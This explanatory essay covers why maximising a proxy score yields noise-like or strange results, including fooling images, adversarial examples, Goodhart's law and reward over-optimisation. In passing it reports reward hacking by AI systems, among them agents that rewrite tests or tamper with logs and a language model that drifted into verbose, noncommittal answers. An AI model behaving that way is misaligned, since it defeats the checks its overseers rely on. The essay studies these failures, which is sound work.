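# Why maximising a score can produce inputs, and worlds, that look like noise

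## The scorer, the search and the environment

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that an image classifier would label with high confidence. Some of the results looked like television static, and the classifier labelled one of these a lion with near certainty. The same classifier was close to the best of its day on ordinary photographs.

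This problem is not specific to pictures. Designers of automatic systems can seldom measure what they want directly, so they measure something that usually goes along with it and have a computer maximise that. The measurement may be sound on every case they thought to check, yet something worthless may still score highest. How strange that worthless thing is depends on the scorer, the search that raises the score, and the environment that determines what the search can produce.

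### The scorer

A scorer is any function that takes an input, a state of the environment or a plan and returns a number. Examples include a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a lion and the points counter of a video game. Some scorers are trained on human feedback and others are written by hand, a distinction that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also makes. For both kinds, the true goal is what the designers want the number to track, such as whether the picture shows a lion, whether the race was won or whether a question was answered truthfully. A scorer that stands in for the true goal is a proxy.

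People adopt a proxy because it agrees with the true goal on ordinary cases. For a learned scorer, ordinary cases are those from its training distribution, meaning the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. The 2014 classifier learned from 1.3 million natural photographs in 1,000 categories. Static was not one of the categories, and nothing in the training established what score it should get.

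Reward hacking is the usual name for scoring well on a proxy while failing the true goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines it so that a single combination of state and action is enough, if the proxy rates that combination far above its true worth. High average accuracy therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking. Suppose a proxy is right in all but one of a million cases. Someone who samples cases at random will probably never find the exception, but a perfect maximiser will pick it every time if it has the highest score.

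### The search

The search is whatever procedure raises the score, and it can be simple. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) used a vision encoder as the scorer. This is a network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that the list for a picture is close to the list for a fitting caption. The search started from a blank white canvas of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 colour values). It picked one value at random, replaced it with a random number, and kept the change only if the canvas moved closer to a chosen caption, such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". It made 50,000 attempts for each caption.

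By the end it had changed about 0.3 per cent of the values, and the canvas still looked white with a few coloured dots. Yet its similarity to the caption averaged 0.33 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. For 94.1 per cent of 1,000 captions, the canvas matched the intended caption better than any of the other 999.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a search selects for a high score. One can measure it by the number of candidates tried, or by how far the result has moved from where the search began. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) takes from earlier work the finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure, and that the gap is a property of the proxy and owes nothing to the optimiser's intent. (A program that recolours pixels at random has no intent to speak of.)

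Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a practical sign of it: the proxy score rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. This sign misses exploits that are present from the first step and those that raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work.

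Searches over pixels handle one input at a time. Training a game player or a text generator is instead a search over policies, the rules for choosing an agent's actions or a generator's outputs. The scorer is then often a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for language models. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they preferred, and training shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) puts it, the policy therefore maximises a model of human judgement and not the judgement itself.

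The same recipe charges the policy for straying from its starting point. The charge uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy P and an old policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. A model that used to answer "yes" half the time and now does so nine times in ten has moved by about 0.37, in natural logarithms. A model that now always gives a reply it used to give once in a thousand tries has moved by about 6.9. The measure thus rises steeply when a policy makes a habit of what used to be rare. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, and the developers choose β, the price of moving away.

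### The environment

The environment determines which inputs the search can produce. In the pixel experiments, the search can produce any image, because any pixel can be any colour. In a game, it can produce only the reachable states, which are those a player's moves can bring about, including through bugs. A robot in a warehouse can bring about only states that physics allows.

Changing these limits can change what the winning input looks like, even if the scorer stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues got images that looked like static when their search could set every pixel separately, and regular, repeating patterns when each image had to come from a small pattern-generating network.

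### Altered photographs and inputs built from nothing

An adversarial example, in the broad sense, is an input found by search that a model gets badly wrong by human judgement. Many papers use the term more narrowly. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) gives the most common definition as an input that is close to a real data point, by some numerical distance, but that the network classifies wrongly with a high score. The standard case is a photograph of a lion, with changes too small to see, that a classifier labels a library.

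A fooling input is an adversarial example that the scorer rates very highly but that resembles nothing meaningful to a person, such as the static lion. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), call such inputs "rubbish class" examples, meaning that a person would put them in none of the available categories. Anyone can see the lion in the altered photograph, so "lion" is still the right answer there, but the right answer for the static is "none of these", which an ordinary classifier cannot give.

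The altered photograph is also little evidence of where the score is highest, because the attacker deliberately stays close to a real picture. A search that starts from a blank canvas has no such constraint. Gupta and colleagues tested whether their dotted canvases were faint versions of real photographs by blending the two in varying proportions. Similarity to the caption often fell sharply in the middle of the blend, sometimes below its value at either end, and recovered only as the mixture neared the photograph. They conclude that the two kinds of picture score highly in different ways. The result is evidence against the idea that the dots are a faint picture of a spaniel, but it does not rule out some other path between the two pictures along which the score stays high, because the test follows only a straight line and a half-and-half blend is itself an odd image.

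### Three meanings of "unrecognisable"

An input that maximises a score can look like noise, with no structure that a person can pick out. It can also be an orderly but alien pattern, with repetition, symmetry and strong colour, that nobody would have asked for. The regular images of 2014 were of this second kind, and systems trained much later drift towards it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which are image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. When training raised a score that a program can check, backgrounds thinned out or vanished and structures that scored well appeared repeatedly. With scorers based on human preferences, the pictures collapsed towards recurring styles, colours and templates. *MIRA* (2025) likewise describes pictures with excessive contrast and colour that score well but look unrealistic.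 Most of these pictures still depict something, so they fall between normal images and alien ones.

Finally, some fakes look ordinary, and a person recognises what they show at once but misjudges them. Late in one training run in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), an image generator began to add people the prompt had not mentioned, and its pictures looked increasingly like animation. A viewer who had not read the prompt might notice nothing wrong.

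After training, the legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) still produced recognisable text rather than noise, but it was more verbose, used more citations and jargon, and persistently avoided committing itself. Its accuracy on 84 held-out items dropped, entirely because of responses that no longer followed the required answer format. Among the few that did follow it, accuracy was somewhat higher than before, so the model may well have kept its ability but stopped using it.

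Noise is therefore one possible result of maximising a score, and evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for the others. A world full of plausible fakes would be bad in a different way from a world that looked like noise.

### Where the error sits

When an optimised result goes wrong, the fault can lie in several places.

- The learned scorer may give bad marks outside its training distribution, as with the lion.
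- A hand-written rule may compute exactly what its programmer wrote, which was not what the programmer wanted. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for riding away; it rode in circles around its starting point.
- The observations may mislead. A scorer rarely has access to the state of the world and works from a camera picture, a log or a test report. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a robot meant to grasp objects had placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp.
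- The agent's world model may be wrong. A world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, and an agent can plan or train inside it. The scorer can then be faultless while the agent pursues a high-scoring future that the real environment will never deliver.

Wang and colleagues classify cases differently, by what the policy exploits, and include those where an agent rewrites the tests or tampers with the logs. In these cases the agent changes the evidence that could have revealed the fault, so an error in the observations is harder to correct than one in the scorer.

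All of these differ from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal. For example, an office robot might be rewarded for bringing parcels to the right person. If the right person always sat by the window during training, the robot may learn to take parcels to the window, a mistake that shows only when the seating changes. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the remedies differ. A more accurate scorer would not have helped this robot, which needed training cases in which the right person sat elsewhere.

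A rough way to tell the cases apart is to run the scorer on the final result. If a bad result scores high, the fault is in the scorer or in the observations it was given. If it scores low, the agent either aimed for a high score and predicted badly, or was aiming at something else.

### Goodhart's remark

The general lesson is older than modern machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets. Each chose the measure of the money supply whose relationship with nominal incomes had been the most stable, and hoped to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen were the worst affected. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned, first-person blog entry that appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

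Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he has called this a throwaway remark. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Later writers have split the law into four mechanisms.

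Both wordings imply that the link between measure and goal will fail, but not what the optimised thing will look like or whether it will resemble noise. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) contains a small model that helps to fill this gap. A lender scores applicants by adding up their features, each multiplied by a weight that the applicants know. Faking a feature by an amount a costs an applicant c·a²/2. For a feature with weight b, the most profitable amount of faking is b/c, which raises the score by b²/c without changing the applicant's real prospects. Doubling the weight quadruples this spurious gain, and halving the cost doubles it. When faking is expensive, the doctored applications stay close to honest ones and look normal. As the cost approaches zero, the faked features grow without limit, beyond anything in the lender's records.

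## How maximising a classifier's score produces noise

An image classifier ends in a list of raw scores, one for each category. A last step, called softmax, turns them into confidences that add up to 1. If S_c(x) is the raw score of category c for image x, the confidence is

p_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(S_j(x)),

where the sum runs over all the categories. Confidence in "lion" therefore depends only on how far the raw score for "lion" is ahead of the others. Nothing in the formula checks whether the image looks like a photograph.

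Gradient ascent is the most direct way to push such a score up. It starts from a flat grey picture or faint static and works out, for every pixel value, how fast the score would rise if that value alone went up slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and one backward pass through the network yields all of them. The program then moves every pixel value a little in whichever direction raises the score, brings back any value that has left the permitted range, and starts again with the new picture. As a formula,

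x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + η · ∇_x S_c(x_t) ),

where x_t is the picture after t steps, ∇_x S_c is the gradient, η is the step size and "clip" brings stray values back into range.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this in addition to the searches described earlier, but they maximised the confidence p_c instead of the raw score. They started from the average of the training photographs plus a little random noise and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99 per cent. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

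Training a network relies on the same calculation. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that training uses gradients to adjust the weights to suit the pictures, while an attacker uses the same gradients to adjust the picture. A network that is easy to train is therefore also easy to search for pictures that score highly.

### A linear example

Suppose the raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) = Σ w_i x_i. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every picture.

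Image files usually store each value in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, which nobody can see. Raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lower every value that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, to the score. That is tiny, but all the contributions have the same sign, and together they come to

150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

Now toss a coin for each pixel value to decide whether it goes up or down. Most of the contributions cancel. What is left over typically grows with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about

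√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015,

and it is as likely to fall as to rise. The ratio between the two results is √150,528, or about 388. For a random pattern to move the score by 5.9, each value would have to change by about 1.5, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1.

Raising one category's raw score by 5.9, with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds of that category by about 365. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the exact change that reverses a linear decision between two classes. Each value moves by 2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁ in the direction that counts against the current answer, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example that sum is about 1,505, so a score of +5 becomes −5 when each value moves by 0.0066, which is less than two of the 255 steps.

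If the search continues, each value with a positive weight rises to its maximum of 1, and each value with a negative weight falls to its minimum of 0. Starting from mid-grey, this raises the score by about 753. The resulting picture is a map of the signs of the weights, so it looks like static if those signs have no visible pattern.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. A map of the signs of its weights had no recognisable connection with either digit. Yet when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range according to that map, the error rate rose to 99 per cent.

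### The experiments of 2014

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune hoped that a search guided by a good classifier would produce recognisable objects, not noise. Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which alters pictures at random, keeps the ones that score better, and needs no gradient. The version they used stored the best picture found so far for every category. In each round it altered one stored picture and compared the result with the stored pictures for all the categories, so an altered version of the picture for one kind of lizard could replace the picture for another.

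They ran it with two encodings, which are ways of describing a picture so that it can mutate. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise and changed independently. The other encoding used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A CPPN is built from functions such as sine waves and bell curves, so one mutation affects many pixels at once and tends to produce symmetry and repetition. CPPNs can draw recognisable things. On the website PicBreeder, people had used them to breed pictures, choosing each generation's parents by eye, and both they and the classifier could often identify the results.

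On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent by generation 200, yet none of the pictures looked like digits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 categories. The static pictures that made the paper famous were therefore exceptions. CPPN pictures reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, about the same as the 86.7 per cent that the classifier gave to real photographs it labelled correctly.

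The CPPN pictures shared features with the objects they were labelled as. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not have guessed the labels, but once told, they could often see which features had earned the score. The search only had to produce features that separate a category from the other 999, not a whole object. Some pictures repeated these features, and when Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies, confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall arrangement of objects.

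Some of these pictures got the same top label from networks that had not been used in the search. Two ImageNet networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the pictures evolved on one of them. The figure was about 20 per cent for two networks of different designs. When the search used the average confidence of three different networks, it still found pictures that scored at least 90 per cent for 231 categories.

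Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by putting the fooling images into an extra category, training a new network and running the search again. With the digits, they repeated this until they had a fifteenth network, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence on new fooling images was still 99.15 per cent. With ImageNet, a single round cut the median for CPPN pictures from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures into the fooling category. It had apparently learned to spot the CPPN style, which is easier than learning to tell when a picture shows nothing.

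### Newer classifiers

The 2014 network, AlexNet, is long obsolete. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later designs. ResNet-50, published in 2016, is a deeper network of the same broad family. ViT-B/16, published in 2021, uses the transformer design also common in language models. They also added their own search, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black canvas, changes one colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the confidence. The table gives the median confidence, in per cent, over the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

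| Classifier | CPPN pictures, 2014 budget | Static, 2014 budget | Static, larger budget | One value at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 28.7 | 79.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 95.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

The 2014 search for static produced a weak result because it made too few tries. With 50,000 tries per category instead of 8,000, the same kind of search raised AlexNet's confidence from 26 per cent to almost 100 per cent. ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool with either of the older methods, while the newest network was the easiest to fool with static. The search that changes one value at a time fooled all three networks while altering less than 4 per cent of the image.

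Retraining helped less than the 2014 result suggests. AlexNet's median for CPPN pictures fell only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, whereas Nguyen's team trained a new one on the enlarged collection, which may explain some of the difference. In one case retraining nearly eliminated the problem it targeted, with the figure for static against ResNet-50 falling from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. But the one-value-at-a-time search, given three times its former budget, still reached 99.7 per cent on the retrained network.

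CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well any picture matches any caption, has the same weakness even though it doesn't use fixed categories. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) found single images that scored highly for many different captions, although people found them either unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions. Images optimised for a few captions also scored well on many others with related meanings.

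### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a deep network is close enough to a weighted sum for the arithmetic above to apply. Many networks consist largely of units that either pass on a signal in proportion or block it, and designers favour such units because they make training easier. The network is then piecewise linear, meaning that it behaves exactly like a weighted sum within each small region of pixel space, and the weights change only between regions.

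To test the idea they altered pictures in a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇_x J(x, y) ),

where J is the training loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low confidence, and ε is the size of the change per pixel. If the score curved sharply, one straight step of this kind should often fail. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, a network trained on handwritten digits got 89.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its mistakes. When they moved a digit steadily along the chosen direction, the raw scores followed a few nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range.

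The account also covers pictures built from nothing, because a weighted sum keeps growing as its input moves away from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to the same kind of network, without any search. The network gave some digit a confidence above one half in 98.35 per cent of cases, and its average confidence in these errors was 92.8 per cent. It labelled 45.3 per cent of the errors "5" and none "8". For a classifier of small photographs in ten categories, adding one gradient step to fresh noise produced a chosen label in 75.3 per cent of tries.

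These noise figures overstate how easily real pictures are misclassified. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, while the digits' pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so much of the noise fell outside the range an image file can hold. The comparison between designs is more informative, because a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, raised no false alarms on the same noise. The effect disappeared without the linear behaviour, but these networks generalise poorly to new pictures.

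*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later presented evidence against it. The 2019 paper calculated exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line through pixel space. The original picture and the altered one lay in different pieces, and the line between them crossed more switches than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. The finding does rule out the simplest version, in which one weighted sum describes the network over the whole step. The idea that many small contributions add up to a large change arguably survives, because it requires only that the score keep rising on average along the line.

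### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Linearity explains how small pixel changes add up, but not why the pattern of changes looks like static to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of the pattern is real evidence about the category, of a kind that people don't use.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

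E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature is non-robust if it helps on ordinary pictures but an adversary can reverse it with changes too small to see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

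The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each training picture imperceptibly until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the picture to match. A dog, for example, might be altered until the classifier called it a cat, then labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked entirely mislabelled. A new network trained on this set and tested on unaltered photographs got 63.3 per cent right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A network trained the same way on a reduced version of ImageNet got 87.9 per cent. Networks trained on correctly labelled pictures scored 95.3 and 96.6 per cent respectively.

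A harder version gave every picture in a category the same wrong label, for instance labelling every dog a cat, so that the visible content consistently taught the wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7 and 64.4 per cent, so the invisible alterations must have carried information that holds for real cats. If separately trained networks pick up the same information, this would explain why a picture that fools one often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the mislabelled set.

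*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these features because their sight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole picture. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of these features are small patterns entangled with visible ones, so a change that looks meaningless can still be related to something meaningful. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the account, describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

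The account does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of visible information leaking into the randomly relabelled set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that make no direct use of such features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. A high-scoring piece of static could therefore contain real evidence of a lion, hit a blind spot, or both. The partial agreement between Nguyen's networks would fit a mixture, but nobody in these experiments ran the direct test of training a network on pictures grown from static.

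### High-dimensional geometry

A search can find inputs that even a very accurate scorer gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task where the right answer is known everywhere. Each data point is a list of 500 numbers at a distance of 1 or 1.3 from the centre, so the data form two spheres, one inside the other. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

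They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors. Then they used gradients to search for errors, rescaling each point after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and remained valid data. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors when the points had fewer than 100 dimensions, though that does not prove there were none.

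Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, a patch with a noticeable share of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

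The same paper studies a simpler network whose errors can be traced to individual weights. After a rotation of the data, the network multiplies each of the 500 squared coordinates by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly only if each weight is between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range. On a random point, the weights that are too large offset the ones that are too small. But a search can find a point whose only nonzero coordinate has a weight outside the range. If that weight is 1.2, such a point on the inner sphere gets a total of 1.2, so the network places it on the outer sphere.

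More training did not always remove errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network from a perfect solution and kept training it, its average loss improved but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps errors could be found again. The original network also made mistakes on points outside the data. It confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. These points are the closest thing in this task to a fooling image.

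It is doubtful how much of this applies to photographs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the data at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry of the data requires. Even on the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method whose classifier stays nearly perfect under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

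Another geometric argument applies more directly to pictures made by starting from grey. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers data that lie on a low-dimensional sheet inside a space of many more dimensions. A classifier can separate the categories well on the sheet and still be wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it. Nguyen and colleagues explained their own results similarly. Their classifier divides the whole of pixel space among 1,000 categories, so the region it assigns to "lion" may be far larger than the part that contains lions, and a picture deep inside that region can get high confidence without being near any real picture of a lion.

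Images other than static can also score highly, including a photograph of a lion and perhaps many pictures that no camera has taken. Which high-scoring image a search finds depends on how the search changes the image at each step.

### How the search shapes the picture

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the elaborate geometry in the CPPN pictures of 2014 came from the search procedure and was not needed to fool a network, since plain noise could do that on smaller datasets.

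The field of feature visualisation makes deliberate use of this freedom. Its aim is to show what a network responds to by maximising one of its outputs, and its practitioners want pictures that a person can read, so they add restraints to the ascent. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had obtained recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in this way before Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method. The simplest restraint shrinks the picture slightly at every step:

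x_{t+1} = (1 − γ) · x_t + η · ∇_x p_c(x_t),

where x is now the difference from the average photograph. With γ at 0.01, Nguyen and colleagues got more recognisable pictures, and the average confidence slipped from 99.99 to 98.59 per cent. In another version they blurred the picture a little after each step and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. With stronger blurring and smaller steps some of the pictures became clearer still, but many categories never reached 99 per cent.

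The linear example shows why blurring should have this effect. Suppose the search has to move pixels in blocks of 8 by 8, all 64 in the same direction. If the signs of the weights are in random order, most of the contributions within a block cancel, and the best possible gain from changes of 1/255 falls from 5.9 to about 0.6. If the weights agree over broad areas, as they would for a patch of sky or fur, the gain hardly falls. A search that moves pixels in large patches therefore loses most of the possible gain from static but little of the gain from broad shapes and colours.

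Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, carried this idea much further. Their score is CLIP's measure of how closely a picture matches a caption. They write the picture as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224:

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

Here P_r is a layer of r by r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the final values between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent adjusts all the layers together. The single pixel of the coarsest layer affects the whole picture, so its gradient sums the effects over every pixel. Changes that work in the same direction across the picture therefore build up quickly. At each of 100 steps, the program averages the gradient over 32 randomly shifted copies of the picture with added noise, and over three CLIP models.

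They compared the full method with two reduced versions. Ascent on the pixels alone gave noise-like patterns. Adding the shifted copies and the extra models produced some structure but no coherent picture. A natural-looking image appeared only when they added the layers, even though no part of the system had been trained to make pictures. Their examples include a volcanic eruption in Iceland, Cambridge on a winter night and a set of national flags, which they call far from perfect but clearly recognisable. In the picture they analysed, the balance of coarse and fine detail was also typical of photographs.

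The layers can still produce any picture, and the finest one could produce static by itself because it has a value for every pixel. But they change which high-scoring picture a short search reaches first. CLIP reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers, so a very large number of pictures must share nearly the same description. According to Fort and Whitaker, these include both natural images and noise-like ones. Their result is good evidence that a scorer trained only to match pictures with captions contains enough information to guide a search to a recognisable volcano. They do not compare the volcano's final score with that of the static, so the result is not evidence that the volcano has the highest score. It also does not show that the same method would produce a picture of a lion by maximising AlexNet's confidence.

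Fort and Whitaker also admit that quality varies from run to run, that some CLIP models work badly for no obvious reason, and that they have no complete theory of why the layers help. Written words in an image can raise its CLIP score, so they also had to subtract part of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the program from spelling out the caption inside the picture.

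## Why the top-scoring state is far from familiar ones

A search returns the highest-scoring image it found, which may not be the highest-scoring image possible. We therefore have to rely partly on general arguments to judge whether the top-scoring image would look familiar. The arguments below make different assumptions, and some predict only that the result will be disappointing, not that it will be strange.

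### Counting the errors

A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels that are each on or off, so there are 2^784, or about 10^236, such images. Even a scorer that is wrong on one image in 10^100 therefore gets about 10^136 of them wrong. There are even more possible text inputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number for the reward models it tested at more than 10^2000.

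The count shows that errors exist, but not that they score highest. An error can be small, or it can lower the score, as when a genuine 3 gets a low score for "3". If clear 3s score 0.99 and all 10^136 misjudged images score 0.6, the top-scoring image is still a 3.

Any conclusion about the top-scoring image depends on an assumption about the size of the errors. If they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest of 10^136 would be about 25 standard deviations above the average, probably enough to beat any real digit. But flipping one pixel usually changes a score very little, so similar images have similar errors, and there are far fewer independent errors than images. There are also many recognisable images. Flipping any ten pixels of a clean 3 gives about 2 × 10^22 variants, and a person would still read nearly all of them as a 3.

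In a task with many steps, a single modest error in the score can change which policy scores highest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth M points, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy score is correct everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way to the goal, where it gives M/20 points per step. If M is 100 and the ordinary state lasts 1,000 steps, reaching the goal earns about 0.1 points per step, while waiting at the stepping stone earns 5. The policy with the highest average score is therefore to wait there and never reach the goal.

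### Extrapolation beyond the training data

Extrapolating a learned formula beyond its training data supplies what counting lacks, a reason for the score to rise in a particular direction.

Suppose the true value of x is G(x) = x − x²/20, but people have observed G only for x between 0 and 1. The line M(x) = x fits those observations to within 0.05. A search that maximises M over x up to 30 picks x = 30, where M is 30 but the true value is −15. The best choice is x = 10, with a true value of 5. A search limited to the observed range would pick x = 1, which is also the best point in that range.

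*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures of this type into four kinds and calls this one extremal Goodhart. It has two forms. In the first, shown in the earlier example, the formula is too simple because it leaves out a term that is negligible in ordinary cases. The second is a change of regime, where even a correct formula stops applying. The paper's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

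*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and notes that it is hard to anticipate because the system's behaviour can change sharply. Of all the arguments here, this one leads most directly to strange results, because the top-scoring state sits at the edge of what the search can reach. But it depends on the proxy continuing to rise outside the data. The radial basis function networks of the previous section respond only near stored points, so their scores fall outside the data. A proxy may also extrapolate correctly, in which case going further does no harm.

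### Selection on a noisy measure

A winner can disappoint even if every candidate is ordinary. Let the proxy be the true value plus an independent error,

M = G + N,

and let a search pick the candidate with the highest M from a large number of random ones. The winner will tend to have a high G, but it will also tend to have a high N, because both help it to win. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

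If G and N are normally distributed with an average of 0, the expected true value of a candidate with proxy m is

m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N)),

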